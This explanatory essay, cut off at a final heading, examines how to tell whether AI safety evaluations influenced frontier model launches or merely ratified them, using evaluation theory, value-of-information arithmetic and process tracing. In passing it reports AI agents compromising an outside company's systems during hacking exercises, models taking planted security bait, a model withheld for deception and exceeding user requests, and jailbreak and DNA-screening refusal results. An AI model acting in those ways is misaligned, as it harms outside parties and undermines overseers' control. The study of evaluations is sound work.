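# How to tell whether safety testing shaped an AI launch or only approved it afterwards

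## What happens between testing an AI model and launching it?

Frontier AI models are the most capable general-purpose AI systems of their day, such as OpenAI's GPT models and Anthropic's Claude models. Before releasing one, the developer tests whether it could help someone make a biological weapon or break into a computer network, and whether it tends to do harmful things that nobody asked for. The developer publishes many of the results in a system card, a report on the model's tests, risks and safeguards that usually comes out on launch day.

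Some launches come late or reach fewer people than they might have, and developers often say safety tests were the reason. Outsiders have trouble checking this, because a company that held a model back over a test result can look much like one that settled the launch first and then published tests to support it. Knowing what a developer does in the weeks before a launch, and when a bad result could still change the plan, helps explain why the two cases look so similar.

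### What the tests measure

A dangerous capability evaluation measures whether a model could help cause severe harm. For one of these, TroubleshootingBench, scientists with PhDs wrote out laboratory procedures they had used themselves, added mistakes, and wrote questions about what had gone wrong. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) reports that GPT-6 Astra, which launched on September 3, 2026, answered 48% of the questions correctly, compared with 36% for a human expert at the 80th percentile. Adjusting for the questions Astra refused raises its score to 63%. Refusing dangerous questions makes a model look less capable than it is, so developers often give testers a version without the refusals.

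A propensity evaluation measures how a model tends to behave, for example whether it deceives users or exceeds its instructions. One of OpenAI's grew out of a real accident in the summer of 2026, when AI agents working through a set of hacking exercises, ExploitGym, compromised the systems of an outside company, Hugging Face. As OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) explains, the company took the hardest exercises and left the surrounding security infrastructure within reach as bait. An earlier model, GPT-5.6 Sol, went for the bait in 56% of the tests when it ran without its production safeguards. Astra never did. (In its launch post two days later, OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra*, the company gives 48% for Sol on what appears to be the same kind of test, a reminder that even the headline numbers need some care.)

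Safeguard evaluations check whether the protections around a model work well enough, usually by attacking them. When OpenAI tried a set of cyber jailbreaks, which are prompts meant to trick a model into giving help it should refuse, Astra refused 91.5% of the requests and Sol refused 59%. A high capability score is much less alarming if the safeguards hold, so a launch decision generally needs both capability and safeguard results.

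### Frameworks and thresholds

At least on paper, a safety framework connects a test score to a launch. This is a published policy in which the developer says which capabilities call for which protections, or for holding a model back. *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025), by the evaluation group METR, counted twelve companies with such a policy. Nine of the twelve set thresholds, which are predefined levels of capability or risk at which the developer promises a stated response. Nine also gave conditions for halting a deployment, and eight for halting development. Companies use different terms for their thresholds, such as Google DeepMind's "Critical Capability Levels".

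OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025), the policy it applied to Astra, has two levels, High and Critical. In biology, a model reaches High if it gives people with basic technical training meaningful help in creating a known biological or chemical threat. In cybersecurity, a model can reach Critical by finding and exploiting unknown flaws in many well-defended real-world systems without human help. A model at either level needs adequate safeguards before release, and a Critical model also needs them during development, whether or not OpenAI plans to release it.

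These thresholds are sentences, and no test returns a sentence. OpenAI therefore attaches "indicative thresholds" to its automated tests, scores that it has decided beforehand will count as a sign that a model may have crossed the line. The 36% on TroubleshootingBench is one. Others are shakier. For a test in which the model predicts how mutations change the behavior of a human protein, OpenAI set the mark at 0.60 after internal discussion and a survey of 14 outside experts, called the choice difficult, and reported 0.40 for Astra. People then weigh the whole body of evidence, so a score over the mark does not settle the matter and neither does a score under it. (Companies also revise their thresholds, which makes for its own problems.)

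Not every model goes through the full set of tests. *Frontier Capability Assessments* (2025), from the industry body Frontier Model Forum, describes a method that takes less work, in which the developer compares a new model with one it has already judged safe enough. More demanding methods test for a specific skill that a would-be attacker lacks, or have novices act out much of an attack with and without the model. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5 includes the simpler kind of comparison near its start, reporting that the new model is not more capable overall than Claude Fable 5, which was already on general release. That comparison probably could not have delayed the launch unless Opus 5 had turned out stronger than expected.

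### From late training to launch day

OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk*, from November 2026, divides a model's life into research, internal deployment and external deployment. GPT-6 Astra went through all three more publicly than most models.

During training, a developer saves successive copies of the model, known as checkpoints or snapshots, and can test any of them. Early results are the easiest to act on because the developer can still change the training, but the Frontier Model Forum warns that a benchmark may not be informative on an early copy, before fine-tuning. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities*, published on August 18, 2026, describes a two-week pause in reinforcement learning, the trial-and-error stage of training, for its latest models intended for release. OpenAI said it slowed down because of the Hugging Face incident and preliminary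 evidence that Astra might be Critical in cybersecurity. On August 7 it had determined that Astra might have reached that level, and it then required monitoring whenever Astra used tools. Its largest planned training run, meant for future versions of Astra, stayed on hold until August 28.

Next, the developer's own staff start using the model, often as a coding agent that writes and runs software. For Astra, OpenAI introduced alignment tests (mostly propensity evaluations) that could block internal use, followed by an initial period of restricted access. Internal use also tests the model. OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) reports that staff using another model, built for long-running tasks, ran into failures that the pre-deployment evaluations had missed. The company paused access, built new evaluations from the failures, and then restored limited access.

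Meanwhile outside testers get snapshots of their own. SecureBio, a nonprofit that studies biological risks, examined several versions of Astra, and OpenAI also included alignment evaluations by the UK's AI Security Institute and Apollo Research in the card. The clearest set of dates, though, belongs to Astra's successor, GPT-6.2 Astra, and comes from SecureBio's *GPT-6.2 Astra Pre-Release Testing Report* (2026):

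| Date (2026) | Event |
|---|---|
| October 26 | SecureBio receives access |
| October 30 | SecureBio delivers preliminary findings |
| November 6 | OpenAI sends updated launch candidates |
| November 13 | SecureBio delivers its final report |
| November 17 | OpenAI launches the model |

A notable finding in the October batch came from a SecureBio benchmark that asks a model to help get around the screening DNA manufacturers use to catch orders for dangerous sequences. OpenAI relies on both the model's own refusals and separate classifiers to block such requests. With the classifiers off, earlier pre-release models had refused every time, but the first version of GPT-6.2 Astra refused only 2.1% of the time. After SecureBio reported this, OpenAI supplied an updated version that refused every request, still with the classifiers off. Versions with the full production safeguards had refused throughout,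 so the fix mattered mainly for people who might get past the classifiers or have trusted access without them.

Eighteen days passed between first access and final report. For GPT-4o, an OpenAI model from 2024, more than 100 outside testers had access to various snapshots of it for several months before deployment, according to the OECD's *Pilot for the Hiroshima AI Reporting Framework 2.0*. The two exercises differ in scope, so the comparison is rough. Still, a company would probably have to delay a launch to fix a serious problem found four days beforehand, but could fix one found months earlier without moving the date.

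Under the framework, OpenAI staff compile the test results into a Capabilities Report and the planned protections into a Safeguards Report. These go to the Safety Advisory Group, a panel of company leaders, which can recommend deployment, ask for more testing, or find the safeguards insufficient and propose other conditions. This is the last stage before launch at which the written procedure clearly allows a test result to affect the decision.

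Companies often launch models in stages. OpenAI first released Astra to a limited set of organizations and promised wider access over the following days. Problems at this stage can still slow the expansion. OpenAI published the system card with the launch on September 3 and edited it several times that month, correcting some health scores and adding caveats to the alignment section. A result that arrives after release can lead to new safeguards or a withdrawal, but it cannot change the original decision to release.

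### The forms a changed launch can take

People tend to picture a test "stopping" a model. That is only the most drastic of several outcomes:

- Cancellation: the developer never releases the model. OpenAI's framework goes some way toward this by requiring a halt to further development at the Critical level until the company has specified adequate safeguards.
- Delay: the model comes out later than it otherwise would have. OpenAI wrote that it had delayed parts of Astra's development and release over several weeks, without giving the date it had originally planned.
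- Restricted access: only some people get the model. In April 2026 Anthropic released Claude Mythos Preview only to a limited group of cyber defenders and providers of critical software infrastructure.
- A withheld feature: everyone gets the model, minus something it can do. In June Anthropic released a single new model in two forms. Claude Fable 5, for general use, blocks tasks in high-risk areas of biology and cybersecurity, while Claude Mythos 5 lifts the relevant blocks for a small number of trusted partners.
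- Added safeguards: the model ships with more protection around it, such as the monitoring that OpenAI put on Astra's use of tools.

These overlap, and Astra's launch combined several of them. Added safeguards are the easiest to overlook, because a test can substantially change what users get without changing the launch date.

### Who decides, and who gets to see

At OpenAI, the Safety Advisory Group has no veto over launches. "OpenAI Leadership", which the framework defines as the chief executive or someone the chief executive designates, makes the final decision and can do so without the group's participation. Leadership also appoints the group's members and chair. The board's Safety and Security Committee can review a decision, and the board can reverse it. Even a firm recommendation from the group therefore affects a launch only if Leadership or the board acts on it.

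The public sees the card and any accompanying blog posts. OpenAI promises to publish the scope of its testing, the results, its reasoning for the deployment decision and any other decisive context, though it allows itself to redact or summarize. Cards usually contain plenty of material, and the one for Fable 5 and Mythos 5 runs to 319 pages, according to the commentary *Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5*. But the reasoning in a card is what the company chose to present after making its decision.

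An outside evaluator knows more about a narrower set of facts: which versions it tested, what it told the developer and when, and how the developer responded. SecureBio can say that the updated version came after its report, but it is less able to say what OpenAI would have done without the report, because the company's own staff might have caught the same problem. Some evaluators are now getting closer access. OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments*, from November 2026, names Apollo Research, Goodfire, METR and Transluce as the first groups to work in a secure on-site environment, under rules that also cover publication and discussions with employees.

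Regulators work mostly from documents that the law requires companies to produce. California's Senate Bill 53 requires large frontier developers to publish a safety framework and comply with it, and the European Union's Code of Practice asks its signatories to define measurable risk tiers. OpenAI (2026) responded to both in May with a separate Frontier Governance Framework, which covers areas including model reporting and incident response. Such compliance documents can show that a company had a procedure, but they need not record whether it changed anyone's mind about a particular model.

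Employees are best placed to tell whether testing shaped a launch, though their access is limited. Any OpenAI employee can request a summary of the test results and the safety group's recommendation, except for highly sensitive parts, and can raise concerns about violations of the framework. The few people who took part in the launch decision know more, but even they may not be sure what the chief executive would have done if the results had been different.

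An outsider can't tell from the Astra card whether the test results changed the launch. In the card, OpenAI reports that the model met the Critical threshold in cybersecurity and that the company strengthened its protections accordingly. Suppose OpenAI had meant to launch in August with lighter protections, but leadership saw the cyber results and delayed the launch until new safeguards passed their tests. Now suppose instead that leadership had settled on early September, and on roughly these safeguards, as soon as staff expected a big jump in hacking ability, and that no plausible test result would have changed either decision. The second case is realistic and wouldn't be improper, since under the framework, staff start work on safeguards when a model merely looks likely to cross a threshold. The test scores and the card would be the same in both cases.

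## What separates influence from ratification?

Whether testing shaped Astra's launch or only approved it afterwards depends on what OpenAI would have done if the scores had been different. Studying the actual scores more closely won't show that.

A test *influences* a launch if the launch would have been different without the test or with a different result. *Ratification* is using a test result to approve or justify a launch decision that no plausible result would have changed. The launch decision includes whether to release the model, when, to whom and with what safeguards.

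The word "plausible" is necessary because nearly any company would cancel a launch if the model guided a tester through building a working bioweapon. If every imaginable result counted, nearly every test would count as influencing the launch. A plausible result is one that people who knew the model would have given a real chance beforehand, though fair-minded observers could disagree about what counts as a real chance.

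Ratification can be done in good faith. A developer that has run thirty tests by the week of the launch may run one more for completeness. Presenting that last test as the reason the company felt able to launch would be misleading.

### The result and the act of testing

A launch can depend on a test's result, or only on whether the developer ran the test. Suppose, for example, that a model either passes or fails a test, and the developer either ships the model or holds it.

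| The developer's policy | Does the launch depend on the result? | Does it depend on running the test? |
|---|---|---|
| Ship unless the model fails | Yes | Only if the model fails |
| Hold unless the model passes | Yes | Only if the model passes |
| Ship once staff have run the test, whatever it finds | No | Yes |
| Ship regardless | No | No |

If a law or a big customer demands a test report, a developer could easily end up shipping once staff have run the test, whatever it finds. Suppose the testing takes two weeks and delays the launch by two weeks. The company can truthfully say that testing delayed its launch, but it is still ratifying, because no result would have changed what it did. So a delay no longer than the testing itself is weak evidence that anybody was prepared to act on the findings.

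People who study evaluations in schools and public programs use the term "process use" for the effects of going through an evaluation, as opposed to the effects of its findings. Michael Patton, who coined the term, recalls in *Discovering Process Use* that when he asked people what they had done with an evaluation's findings, they would answer and then almost always add that going through the process had mattered more. An example from AI is the Hugging Face break-in, which helped bring about OpenAI's August pause regardless of how any model scored on the hacking exercises.

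Expecting a test can also influence a launch. If staff know that a model will face a jailbreak test in October, they have good reason to fix its refusals in September, and the October pass then looks like a formality. Any estimate of what would have happened without the test therefore has to assume that staff weren't expecting one.

### How organizations use evaluations

In 1979 Carol Weiss, who had spent years studying what American officials did with social research, distinguished seven meanings of "using" it. According to AcaWiki's summary of the paper, *The Many Meanings of Research Utilization*, Weiss thought that a study directly settles a decision only when many conditions are met. Someone with the authority to decide has to face a well-defined decision. The decision has to depend at least partly on information, and clear findings have to arrive while that person is still deciding.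 The findings also can't conflict with strong political interests. Weiss called it "wildly optimistic" to expect all this from commissioned research.

An AI launch meets most of these conditions better than a government program does. It has a date, a person who decides whether to launch, and tests that staff run for that decision. The condition about interests is the hardest to meet, because a bad result shortly before launch threatens revenue the company may already be counting on.

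Later researchers reduced the meanings to a few types. One is *instrumental* use, in which a decision maker applies a finding directly to a decision. OpenAI's handling of GPT-6.1 Astra looks like an example. The company had planned to launch the model in October 2026, but confirmed on September 28 that it would not. Ray (2026) reports in *OpenAI Shelves Newest AI Model After It 'Didn’t Quite Meet the Bar'* that Saachi Jain, OpenAI's head of safety systems, said the model had shown what the company considered high levels of deception and a willingness to go beyond what users had asked of it. If OpenAI would have launched a better-behaved version on schedule, the findings directly influenced the launch.

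*Conceptual* use is slower. A finding changes how people think about a problem without settling any particular decision. Carrie Conaway recounts that Weiss believed officials mostly used research this way. Weiss later gave a class at MIT the example of DARE, a program in which police officers taught American schoolchildren to refuse drugs. According to the notes in MIT OpenCourseWare's *Evaluation’s Impact*, evaluations found that the program had no effect on later drug use, but school districts continued it. Eight years after the first results, many districts were cutting the program back, but this was partly because teenage drug use no longer felt like a crisis, so it is unclear how much the evaluations contributed.

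The closest AI parallel may be the "safety case" (a structured argument that a system is safe enough) that Google DeepMind published for Gemini 2.5 Pro. It used tests of stealth and situational awareness (roughly, how well a model understands its own circumstances) to argue that the model could not cause severe harm by secretly pursuing its own goals. Six outside reviewers spent about a day a week on it for three months. *Lessons from External Review of DeepMind's Scheming Inability Safety Case* (2026) reports that they could not tell whether the safety case had played a part in the deployment decision or was only exploratory research. If it was research, its effect was probably conceptual, giving staff a way of thinking about which abilities to watch for in later models. That might influence a launch two years later without changing the Gemini 2.5 launch.

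Use can also be *symbolic*, meaning that an organization gathers information mainly to look as though it decides things properly. Feldman and March (1981) argued that organizations systematically collect more information than they use, and keep asking for more, because using information has become a sign of competence. Eight to Late's *The unspoken life of information in organisations* (2012) quotes their observation that organizations "act first and receive requested information later." No developer announces that it has done this with a safety test, so any AI example has to be conditional. Anthropic's comparison of Claude Opus 5 with the already released Fable 5 is a possible example. If the company's leaders had assumed the result in advance and settled the launch on that basis, the comparison was ratification, though it served the respectable purpose of reassuring readers.

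The National Research Council's *Using Science as Evidence in Public Policy* (2012) quotes and agrees with the view that public officials use science more often to justify an opinion than to change one. The pattern may be weaker at AI companies, because officials rarely get findings as timely as a pre-launch test, but it is still a reason not to assume that a published result influenced the launch decision. The decision can also influence the test, which is worse than ratification. MIT Sloan Management Review's *Is Decision-Based Evidence Making Necessarily Bad?* warns that subordinates shape evidence to fit what they think their leaders expect.

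One episode can involve several kinds of use. NPR's *OpenAI delays latest model over security concerns, as industry faces pressure* (2026) notes that OpenAI made its GPT-6.1 announcement a day before AI executives were due to meet President Trump, while technology companies were under pressure over how people could abuse their models. OpenAI may have acted on the findings and also been glad to be seen doing so. The National Research Council warns that the kinds of use blur together, that researchers can't know what users of evidence are thinking, and that the users themselves probably can't draw sharp distinctions.

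It makes sense to define influence by what the company would have done without the test, whatever its motives for testing. A test ordered purely to reassure the public might still stop a launch if the result is alarming. The evaluation researchers Gary Henry and Melvin Mark made a related proposal in 2003. They argued that "use" was too narrow a word and that their field should study an evaluation's "influence", including how a finding spreads from one person to colleagues and then to the whole organization.

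### The clean-pass problem

Suppose a company tests whether a model can help make a biological weapon. The model does badly, and the launch goes ahead on the planned day. If the company would have held back a model that did well, the test influenced the launch, because a different result would have changed it. If the company would have launched either way, the test only ratified the decision. An outsider who sees only the pass can't tell these two cases apart.

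Many tests are meant to work without often blocking a launch. *From More to Better* (2026), which covers testing in product development, describes some evaluations as guardrails, which check for rare but damaging failures that could block a launch even if the product has improved on average. Others, such as a test of one particular debugging task, help developers find and fix a weakness and may never need to block anything. It would be a mistake to treat the debugging test as a failed guardrail, or to expect a guardrail to block something every few months to prove that it works.

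Amazon's safety framework shows how little record a passing test result might leave. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) quotes a passage in which Amazon promises that its testing team will report any result over a critical threshold to senior leadership, including the chief security officer and legal counsel. Senior leaders then review the plan for reducing the risk and consider the safeguard tests as part of a "go/no-go decision". Staff review the other results during the launch process, but a result under the threshold does not trigger the special report. A model that stays under every threshold could therefore reach customers without any senior executive having recorded what would have happened if it had crossed one.

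An unbroken run of approvals, then, does not prove ratification. A developer whose last ten models all passed may have a test it would never act on, or it may have built ten models that were safe enough. It may also have caught the problems earlier, while they were cheap to fix. (The run doesn't prove influence either, which companies with spotless records tend not to dwell on.)

### When is a test worth running?

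In 1966 Ronald Howard, a professor at Stanford, worked out how to put a value on information for someone making a decision. *The Fair Price to Pay a Spy* walks through Howard's example, in which a construction company is bidding for a government contract that will go to the lowest bidder, and wants to know how much to pay a spy to find out the lowest rival bid. *The Value of Information in War* gives the general rule that information is worth the expected gain from the better decisions it leads to. If the company has already sealed its bid and can't change it, the spy's report is worth nothing, however accurate it is.

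The same reasoning applies to a safety test. In this invented example, a developer thinks there is a 5% chance that its new model is dangerous. Launching brings a gain of 100, but if the model is dangerous, it also causes harm of 1,000. Holding the model back brings neither gain nor harm. The available test catches 80% of dangerous models and wrongly flags 10% of safe ones.

Among 1,000 such models, 50 would be dangerous, and the test would flag 40 of them. It would also flag 95 of the 950 safe models. Of the 135 flagged models, 40 would be dangerous, so a flag raises the probability that a model is dangerous from 5% to 29.6%. Of the 865 models that pass, 10 would be dangerous, so a pass lowers that probability to about 1.2%.

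Without the test, the developer would launch, because the gain of 100 is larger than the expected harm of 50 (5% of 1,000). After a flag, the expected harm is 296, so it doesn't launch. After a pass, the expected harm is about 12, so it launches with an expected net benefit of 88.4. Since 86.5% of models pass, a developer that tests first can expect a net benefit of 0.865 × 88.4, or 76.5, compared with 50 if it doesn't test. The test is worth the difference, 26.5.

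Now raise the gain from launching to 400 and leave everything else alone:

| | Gain of 100 | Gain of 400 |
|---|---|---|
| Expected benefit of launching without a test | 50 | 350 |
| Expected benefit of launching after a pass | 88.4 | 388.4 |
| Expected benefit of launching after a flag | −196.3 | 103.7 |
| Best choice after a flag | Hold | Launch |
| Value of the test | 26.5 | 0 |

With 400 at stake, the developer ships after either result, so the test has no value for the decision. Even if the developer's staff ran the test with great care and published every number, the test would only ratify the launch. The test and the model are the same in both columns. Whether a test influences a launch depends partly on how badly the developer wants to launch, and readers can't learn that from a description of the test, however detailed.

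The decision to launch also depends on how often the test raises false alarms. If it wrongly flagged only 5% of safe models, a flag would mean a 45.7% chance of danger, and even the developer with 400 to gain would hold the launch. So a company that ships after a flag isn't necessarily reckless, because its test may raise too many false alarms to be worth acting on. But it is then unclear why the company would publish the result as evidence of safety.

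At the other extreme, suppose the gain is only 30. Without a test, the developer would hold the model back, because the expected harm of 50 is larger. A pass changes that decision by making the launch worthwhile, and the test is worth about 16.

In the example, even if the developer with 100 to gain would hold every flagged model, each new model has an 86.5% chance of passing. If the results are independent, ten models in a row would all pass about 23% of the time. A long run of approvals should still make an observer somewhat more confident that testing only ratified the launches. How much more depends on how likely each kind of developer was to produce such a run.

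The 26.5 is also the largest burden this developer should accept from the test, including any delay. *The science and practice of proportionality in AI risk evaluations* (2026) similarly recommends weighing a test's informational value against its burden, and suggests starting with less burdensome tests. A model that clearly fails a simplified version of a dangerous task is unlikely to manage the full task, so the simplified test may be enough to make the decision.

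### Payoffs that nobody publishes

Developers don't publish figures for the gain from a launch or the harm from a disaster, and many probably don't have them, so an observer can't put exact numbers into the formula. But only the ratio of the two figures matters. In the example, the developer holds the launch whenever the risk after a flag is higher than the gain divided by the harm. That risk is 29.6%, so an observer needs to know only whether the ratio is above or below it. The ratio is 10% in one column of the table and 40% in the other, and even a rough idea of the stakes would be enough to tell those apart.

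The ratio uses the harm as the developer counts it. Suppose a dangerous launch would cost society 1,000, but the company expects to bear only 200 of that in lawsuits and lost customers. With a gain of 100, its ratio is 50% instead of 10%, and it launches despite a flag that should have stopped it. The ratio can also change quickly. If a rival announces a strong model, the company may suddenly lose much more by waiting, and a test that would have stopped the launch a week earlier no longer can.

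A company's actions reveal something about its payoffs. If OpenAI held GPT-6.1 Astra because of the test findings, it must have judged that those findings made holding the model better than launching in October. It doesn't follow that OpenAI would hold a model with more money at stake.

Asking decision makers what research they would use is less reliable than it sounds. In an early study that Weiss described to the MIT class, officials and others working in mental health read summaries of 50 research projects and said which they would be likely to rely on. To Weiss's surprise, they rated research that challenged existing policy as more useful. Yet the school districts kept a program they liked for years despite real evidence against it. Some had a decent reason, because they valued children getting to know a police officer, which the program offered even if its lessons did nothing about drugs.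 In the terms of the example, their gain was larger than the evaluators had assumed.

Developers could make influence easier to tell from ratification by writing down what would change their minds. *What Makes an Evaluation Useful?* (2025) advises them to specify which decisions depend on an evaluation before they start building it. *Evaluation Cards* (2026) asks that reports name those decisions and the outcomes that would trigger specific actions, such as not shipping or redesigning. European rules are less helpful. They require companies to give their reasons for proceeding with a deployment, according to *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* (2026), but a company can do that without saying what would have stopped it.

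### When the model ships either way

Another objection is that the example has only two options, ship or hold, while developers often ship with added safeguards. On this view, the criterion would wrongly dismiss a test that led to those safeguards if the company was always going to release the model.

A test can influence a launch without being able to stop it, because a developer can ship a model in more than one way. For example, the developer with 400 to gain might also have the option of adding safeguards that cost 50 but prevent 90% of the harm. Without a test, it would leave them out, for an expected benefit of 350 rather than 345. It would do the same after a pass. After a flag, the safeguards raise the expected benefit from about 104 to about 320, so it would add them. Having this option raises the test's value from zero to about 29, even though the model ships whatever the result.

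Such a test influenced the safeguards but not the decision to ship, so a company that says "testing shaped our launch" ought to say which part of the launch it means. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) likewise includes safeguards, alongside deployment decisions, among the things evaluation findings need to affect to be of value.

A developer can add safeguards only if somebody has time to build them. *Reliability of AI Agents* (2026), which follows one firm's AI deployment over five months, starts from the premise that an evaluation has value only if a repair depends on it. Findings arrived every two weeks, but the firm changed its production system only three times. This suggests that the firm had plenty of information but too little capacity for repairs, although bundling many fixes into a few releases would produce the same record. A frontier developer without spare engineers or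 a fallback version may be able to change only the launch date in response to a late result.

The timing was luckier for GPT-6.2 Astra. SecureBio's finding about DNA screening came early enough for OpenAI to fix the model, but nothing in the published dates suggests that it changed the launch date.

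## How much does each piece of evidence prove?

Outsiders can't rerun a launch without the test, and they rarely know what the company's leaders thought they stood to gain or lose. They have to work from traces, such as a launch date, a leaked memo or a remark in an interview. Political scientists use a method called process tracing to find the cause of a single event from this kind of evidence. They work out what the record should contain if each rival explanation were true, and then they look for it.

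Collier (2011), in *Understanding Process Tracing*, suggests starting with a timeline. The next step is usually to look for the links between the supposed cause and its effect, and a dispute over the 2000 US presidential election shows how much those links can matter. On election night, the national media announced that Al Gore had won Florida 12 minutes before the polls closed in the state's western Panhandle, where most voters favored George W. Bush. John Lott used a statistical comparison to estimate that premature announcements had cut Bush's margin by 7,500 to 37,500 votes. Henry Brady instead followed the steps by which the news could have kept a Bush supporter at home. In the reconstruction by Clarke, in *Process Tracing*, about 379,000 people in the Panhandle meant to vote, but at most 4,200 of them had still to do so when the news came. At most 840 of those would have heard it, at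 most 560 of the 840 were Bush supporters, and at most 56 gave up on voting. (Lott's estimate also seems to cover an earlier false report that the polls had closed, so the two figures aren't strictly comparable.)

A launch has links of this kind too. A bad test result delays a launch only if it reaches somebody who can move the date, while the date is still open, and that person moves it because of the result. Mahoney (2012), in *The Logic of Process Tracing Tests in the Social Sciences*, explains why it helps to examine such steps separately. Suppose the company would not have delayed the launch without an objection from its safety group, and the group would not have objected without the test result. Then the company would not have delayed the launch without the result, and each of these two steps is probably easier to establish than a direct link between the result and the delay.

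Dates can show that a test result came before a launch delay, but not that it caused the delay. *Process Tracing and the Problem of Evaluating Causal Relationships Within a Case* (2026) treats judging individual causal links like this one as a problem that researchers still face.

### Four kinds of test

In 1997 the political scientist Stephen Van Evera named several tests for judging an explanation against evidence. Andrew Bennett later sorted them by whether the evidence must exist if the explanation is true, and whether finding it is enough to establish the explanation. Collier adapts Bennett's scheme. Both criteria can be applied to the claim that a bad test result delayed a particular launch.

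When the answer to both questions is no, the evidence is a *straw in the wind*, which makes the claim a little more or less believable. One example is a launch two weeks after the date in a leaked schedule. A bad safety test result could have caused the delay, but so could a chip shortage or a bug in the app, and technology companies often miss their launch dates.

A *hoop* is a condition that must be met for a claim to remain possible. For example, if a bad test result delayed the launch, the company's leaders must have known about the result before they postponed. If they postponed on Monday and didn't see any results until Thursday, the claim can be rejected. If they saw the results first, the claim remains possible, but so do other explanations for the delay.

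Mahoney points out that some hoops are narrower than others, and that getting through a narrow one is real support. The economists Jean Drèze and Amartya Sen argued that women in the Indian state of Kerala have high status. If so, Kerala should do well on female literacy and life expectancy. It does, and few comparably poor places can match it, so the figures give their argument considerable support. "The company finished testing before it launched" is a much wider hoop, because nearly every developer gets through it, including those that would have launched regardless.

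A *smoking gun* is evidence that would be very hard to explain if the claim were false, such as a dated memo in which the chief executive moves the launch from the 3rd to the 24th because the model failed a bioweapons test the day before. Executives seldom blame a failed test in writing for a delay they wanted for other reasons. The absence of a memo weakens the claim only somewhat, since the chief executive may have given the order out loud.

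*Doubly decisive* evidence settles the matter either way. Imagine a company that can change a launch date only by entering the change, and the reason for it, in a log that nobody can alter. If a bad result delayed the launch, the log has to contain an entry giving that reason. If there is no such entry, the claim is false. (Even this assumes that staff enter their real reasons.)

Single pieces of evidence this strong are rare. Collier notes that investigators more often reach a firm conclusion by combining weaker pieces and ruling out other explanations. For a delayed launch, that could mean showing that the company had enough chips, a finished app and no request from a regulator to wait. This method works only if the investigator has considered the right explanation, and an outsider may not have thought of it.

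### Putting numbers on the evidence

The four names give only a rough idea of how far a piece of evidence should move somebody's opinion. Bayes' rule, a basic result of probability theory, gives the amount:

posterior odds = prior odds × likelihood ratio

The prior odds are how strongly an observer favors one explanation over another before seeing the evidence. For example, a 20% chance is odds of 1 to 4. The likelihood ratio is how probable the evidence is under the first explanation, divided by how probable it is under the second. Multiplying the prior odds by the likelihood ratio gives the posterior odds, which are how strongly the observer should favor the first explanation after seeing the evidence.

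In an invented example, an observer thinks there is a 20% chance that testing influenced a launch and an 80% chance that it only approved the launch, ignoring other possibilities for simplicity. The observer then learns when the testing finished. If testing influenced the launch, there is a 95% chance that it finished beforehand. The other 5% covers cases where leaders acted on early results while the full set of tests was still running. If testing only approved the launch, the chance is still 70%, because a company that wants a system card ready for launch day has to finish its tests by then.

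Next the observer looks for a dated memo changing the launch date because of the test result. Such a memo turns up in 30% of cases where testing shaped the launch. The figure is low because testing often shapes a launch without leading to such a memo, most obviously when the model passes a test that would have stopped the launch if it had failed. Such a memo also turns up in 2% of cases where testing only approved the launch afterwards, because somebody will occasionally blame a test for a delay that the company wanted anyway.

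| What the observer learns | Likely under influence | Likely under ratification | Likelihood ratio | Chance of influence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Testing finished before launch | 95% | 70% | 1.36 | Rises from 20% to 25% |
| Testing finished after launch | 5% | 30% | 0.17 | Falls from 20% to 4% |
| Testing finished before, and there is a memo | 30% | 2% | 15 | Rises from 25% to 84% |
| Testing finished before, and there is no memo | 70% | 98% | 0.71 | Falls from 25% to 20% |

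(In the last two rows, the percentages and the ratio are for the memo alone.)

In an example with 1,000 launches, testing influenced 200 and ratified 800. It finished in time for 190 of the influenced launches and 560 of the ratified ones, so testing influenced 190 of the 750 launches with timely testing, or 25%. Among those 750, the memo exists for 57 influenced launches and about 11 ratified ones. Testing therefore influenced 57 of the about 68 launches with both timely testing and a memo, or 84%.

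Timing is a hoop test here, since good timing barely helps the claim and bad timing nearly rules it out. Finding the memo would strongly support the claim, but not finding it barely weakens it. An observer who finds good timing and no memo would therefore still put the claim's probability at almost exactly the initial 20%.

The most important number in the table is probably the 2%, the chance that a ratified launch produces a memo. A memo is convincing because companies rarely write one for show. If influenced launches produced a memo 60% of the time instead of 30%, finding one would raise the chance of influence to 91%, not much more than 84%. But if ratified launches produced one 10% of the time instead of 2%, finding one would raise it only to about 50%.

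Fairfield and Charman (2017), in *Explicit Bayesian analysis for process tracing*, recommend measuring likelihood ratios in decibels, the unit used for the loudness of sound. A ratio in decibels is ten times its base-10 logarithm, so an observer can add decibels instead of multiplying ratios. In the example, the prior is −6.0 decibels, the timing adds 1.3 and the memo adds 11.8. The total is 7.1 decibels, or odds of about 5 to 1, which is the same 84%.

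The decibel scale also helps people avoid overrating evidence. The statistician I. J. Good thought that one decibel was about the smallest change in belief that people can reliably judge, so the timing evidence is barely noticeable. Fairfield and Charman suggest calling evidence decisive at around 30 decibels, a ratio of 1,000 to 1. By that standard, even the memo falls well short of being a smoking gun. Weak clues can add up, though, as Mahoney also argues. Seven independent straws in the wind, each 1.5 times as likely if testing shaped the launch, would have a combined ratio of about 17 and outweigh the memo.

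### Compared with what?

A piece of evidence can be strong against one rival explanation and nearly useless against another. Fairfield and Charman show this with a case from Fairfield's research. In 2005 Chile's right-wing opposition accepted the end of a tax subsidy that mostly benefited the rich. Fairfield argues that the president shamed the opposition into it during an election campaign about inequality. Members of the governing coalition said in interviews that they had considered ending the subsidy in several earlier reforms but dropped the idea each time because the right resisted.

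Fairfield and Charman judged the interviews about 1,000 times as likely under Fairfield's explanation as under the rival explanation that Chile's party system encourages consensus, because Chile had the same party system during all those failed attempts. Another rival explanation is that the right's wealthy supporters had less money at stake by 2005. The ratio there was only about 2, because that explanation fits the earlier failures nearly as well as Fairfield's does.

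Ratification also covers several situations. A company whose launch slipped because of a chip shortage has little reason to write a memo blaming a safety test, but a company that wants to impress a regulator has a strong reason to write one. The 2% in the example averages over situations like these, so an observer who knows which one applies should use a different figure.

### When both explanations are true

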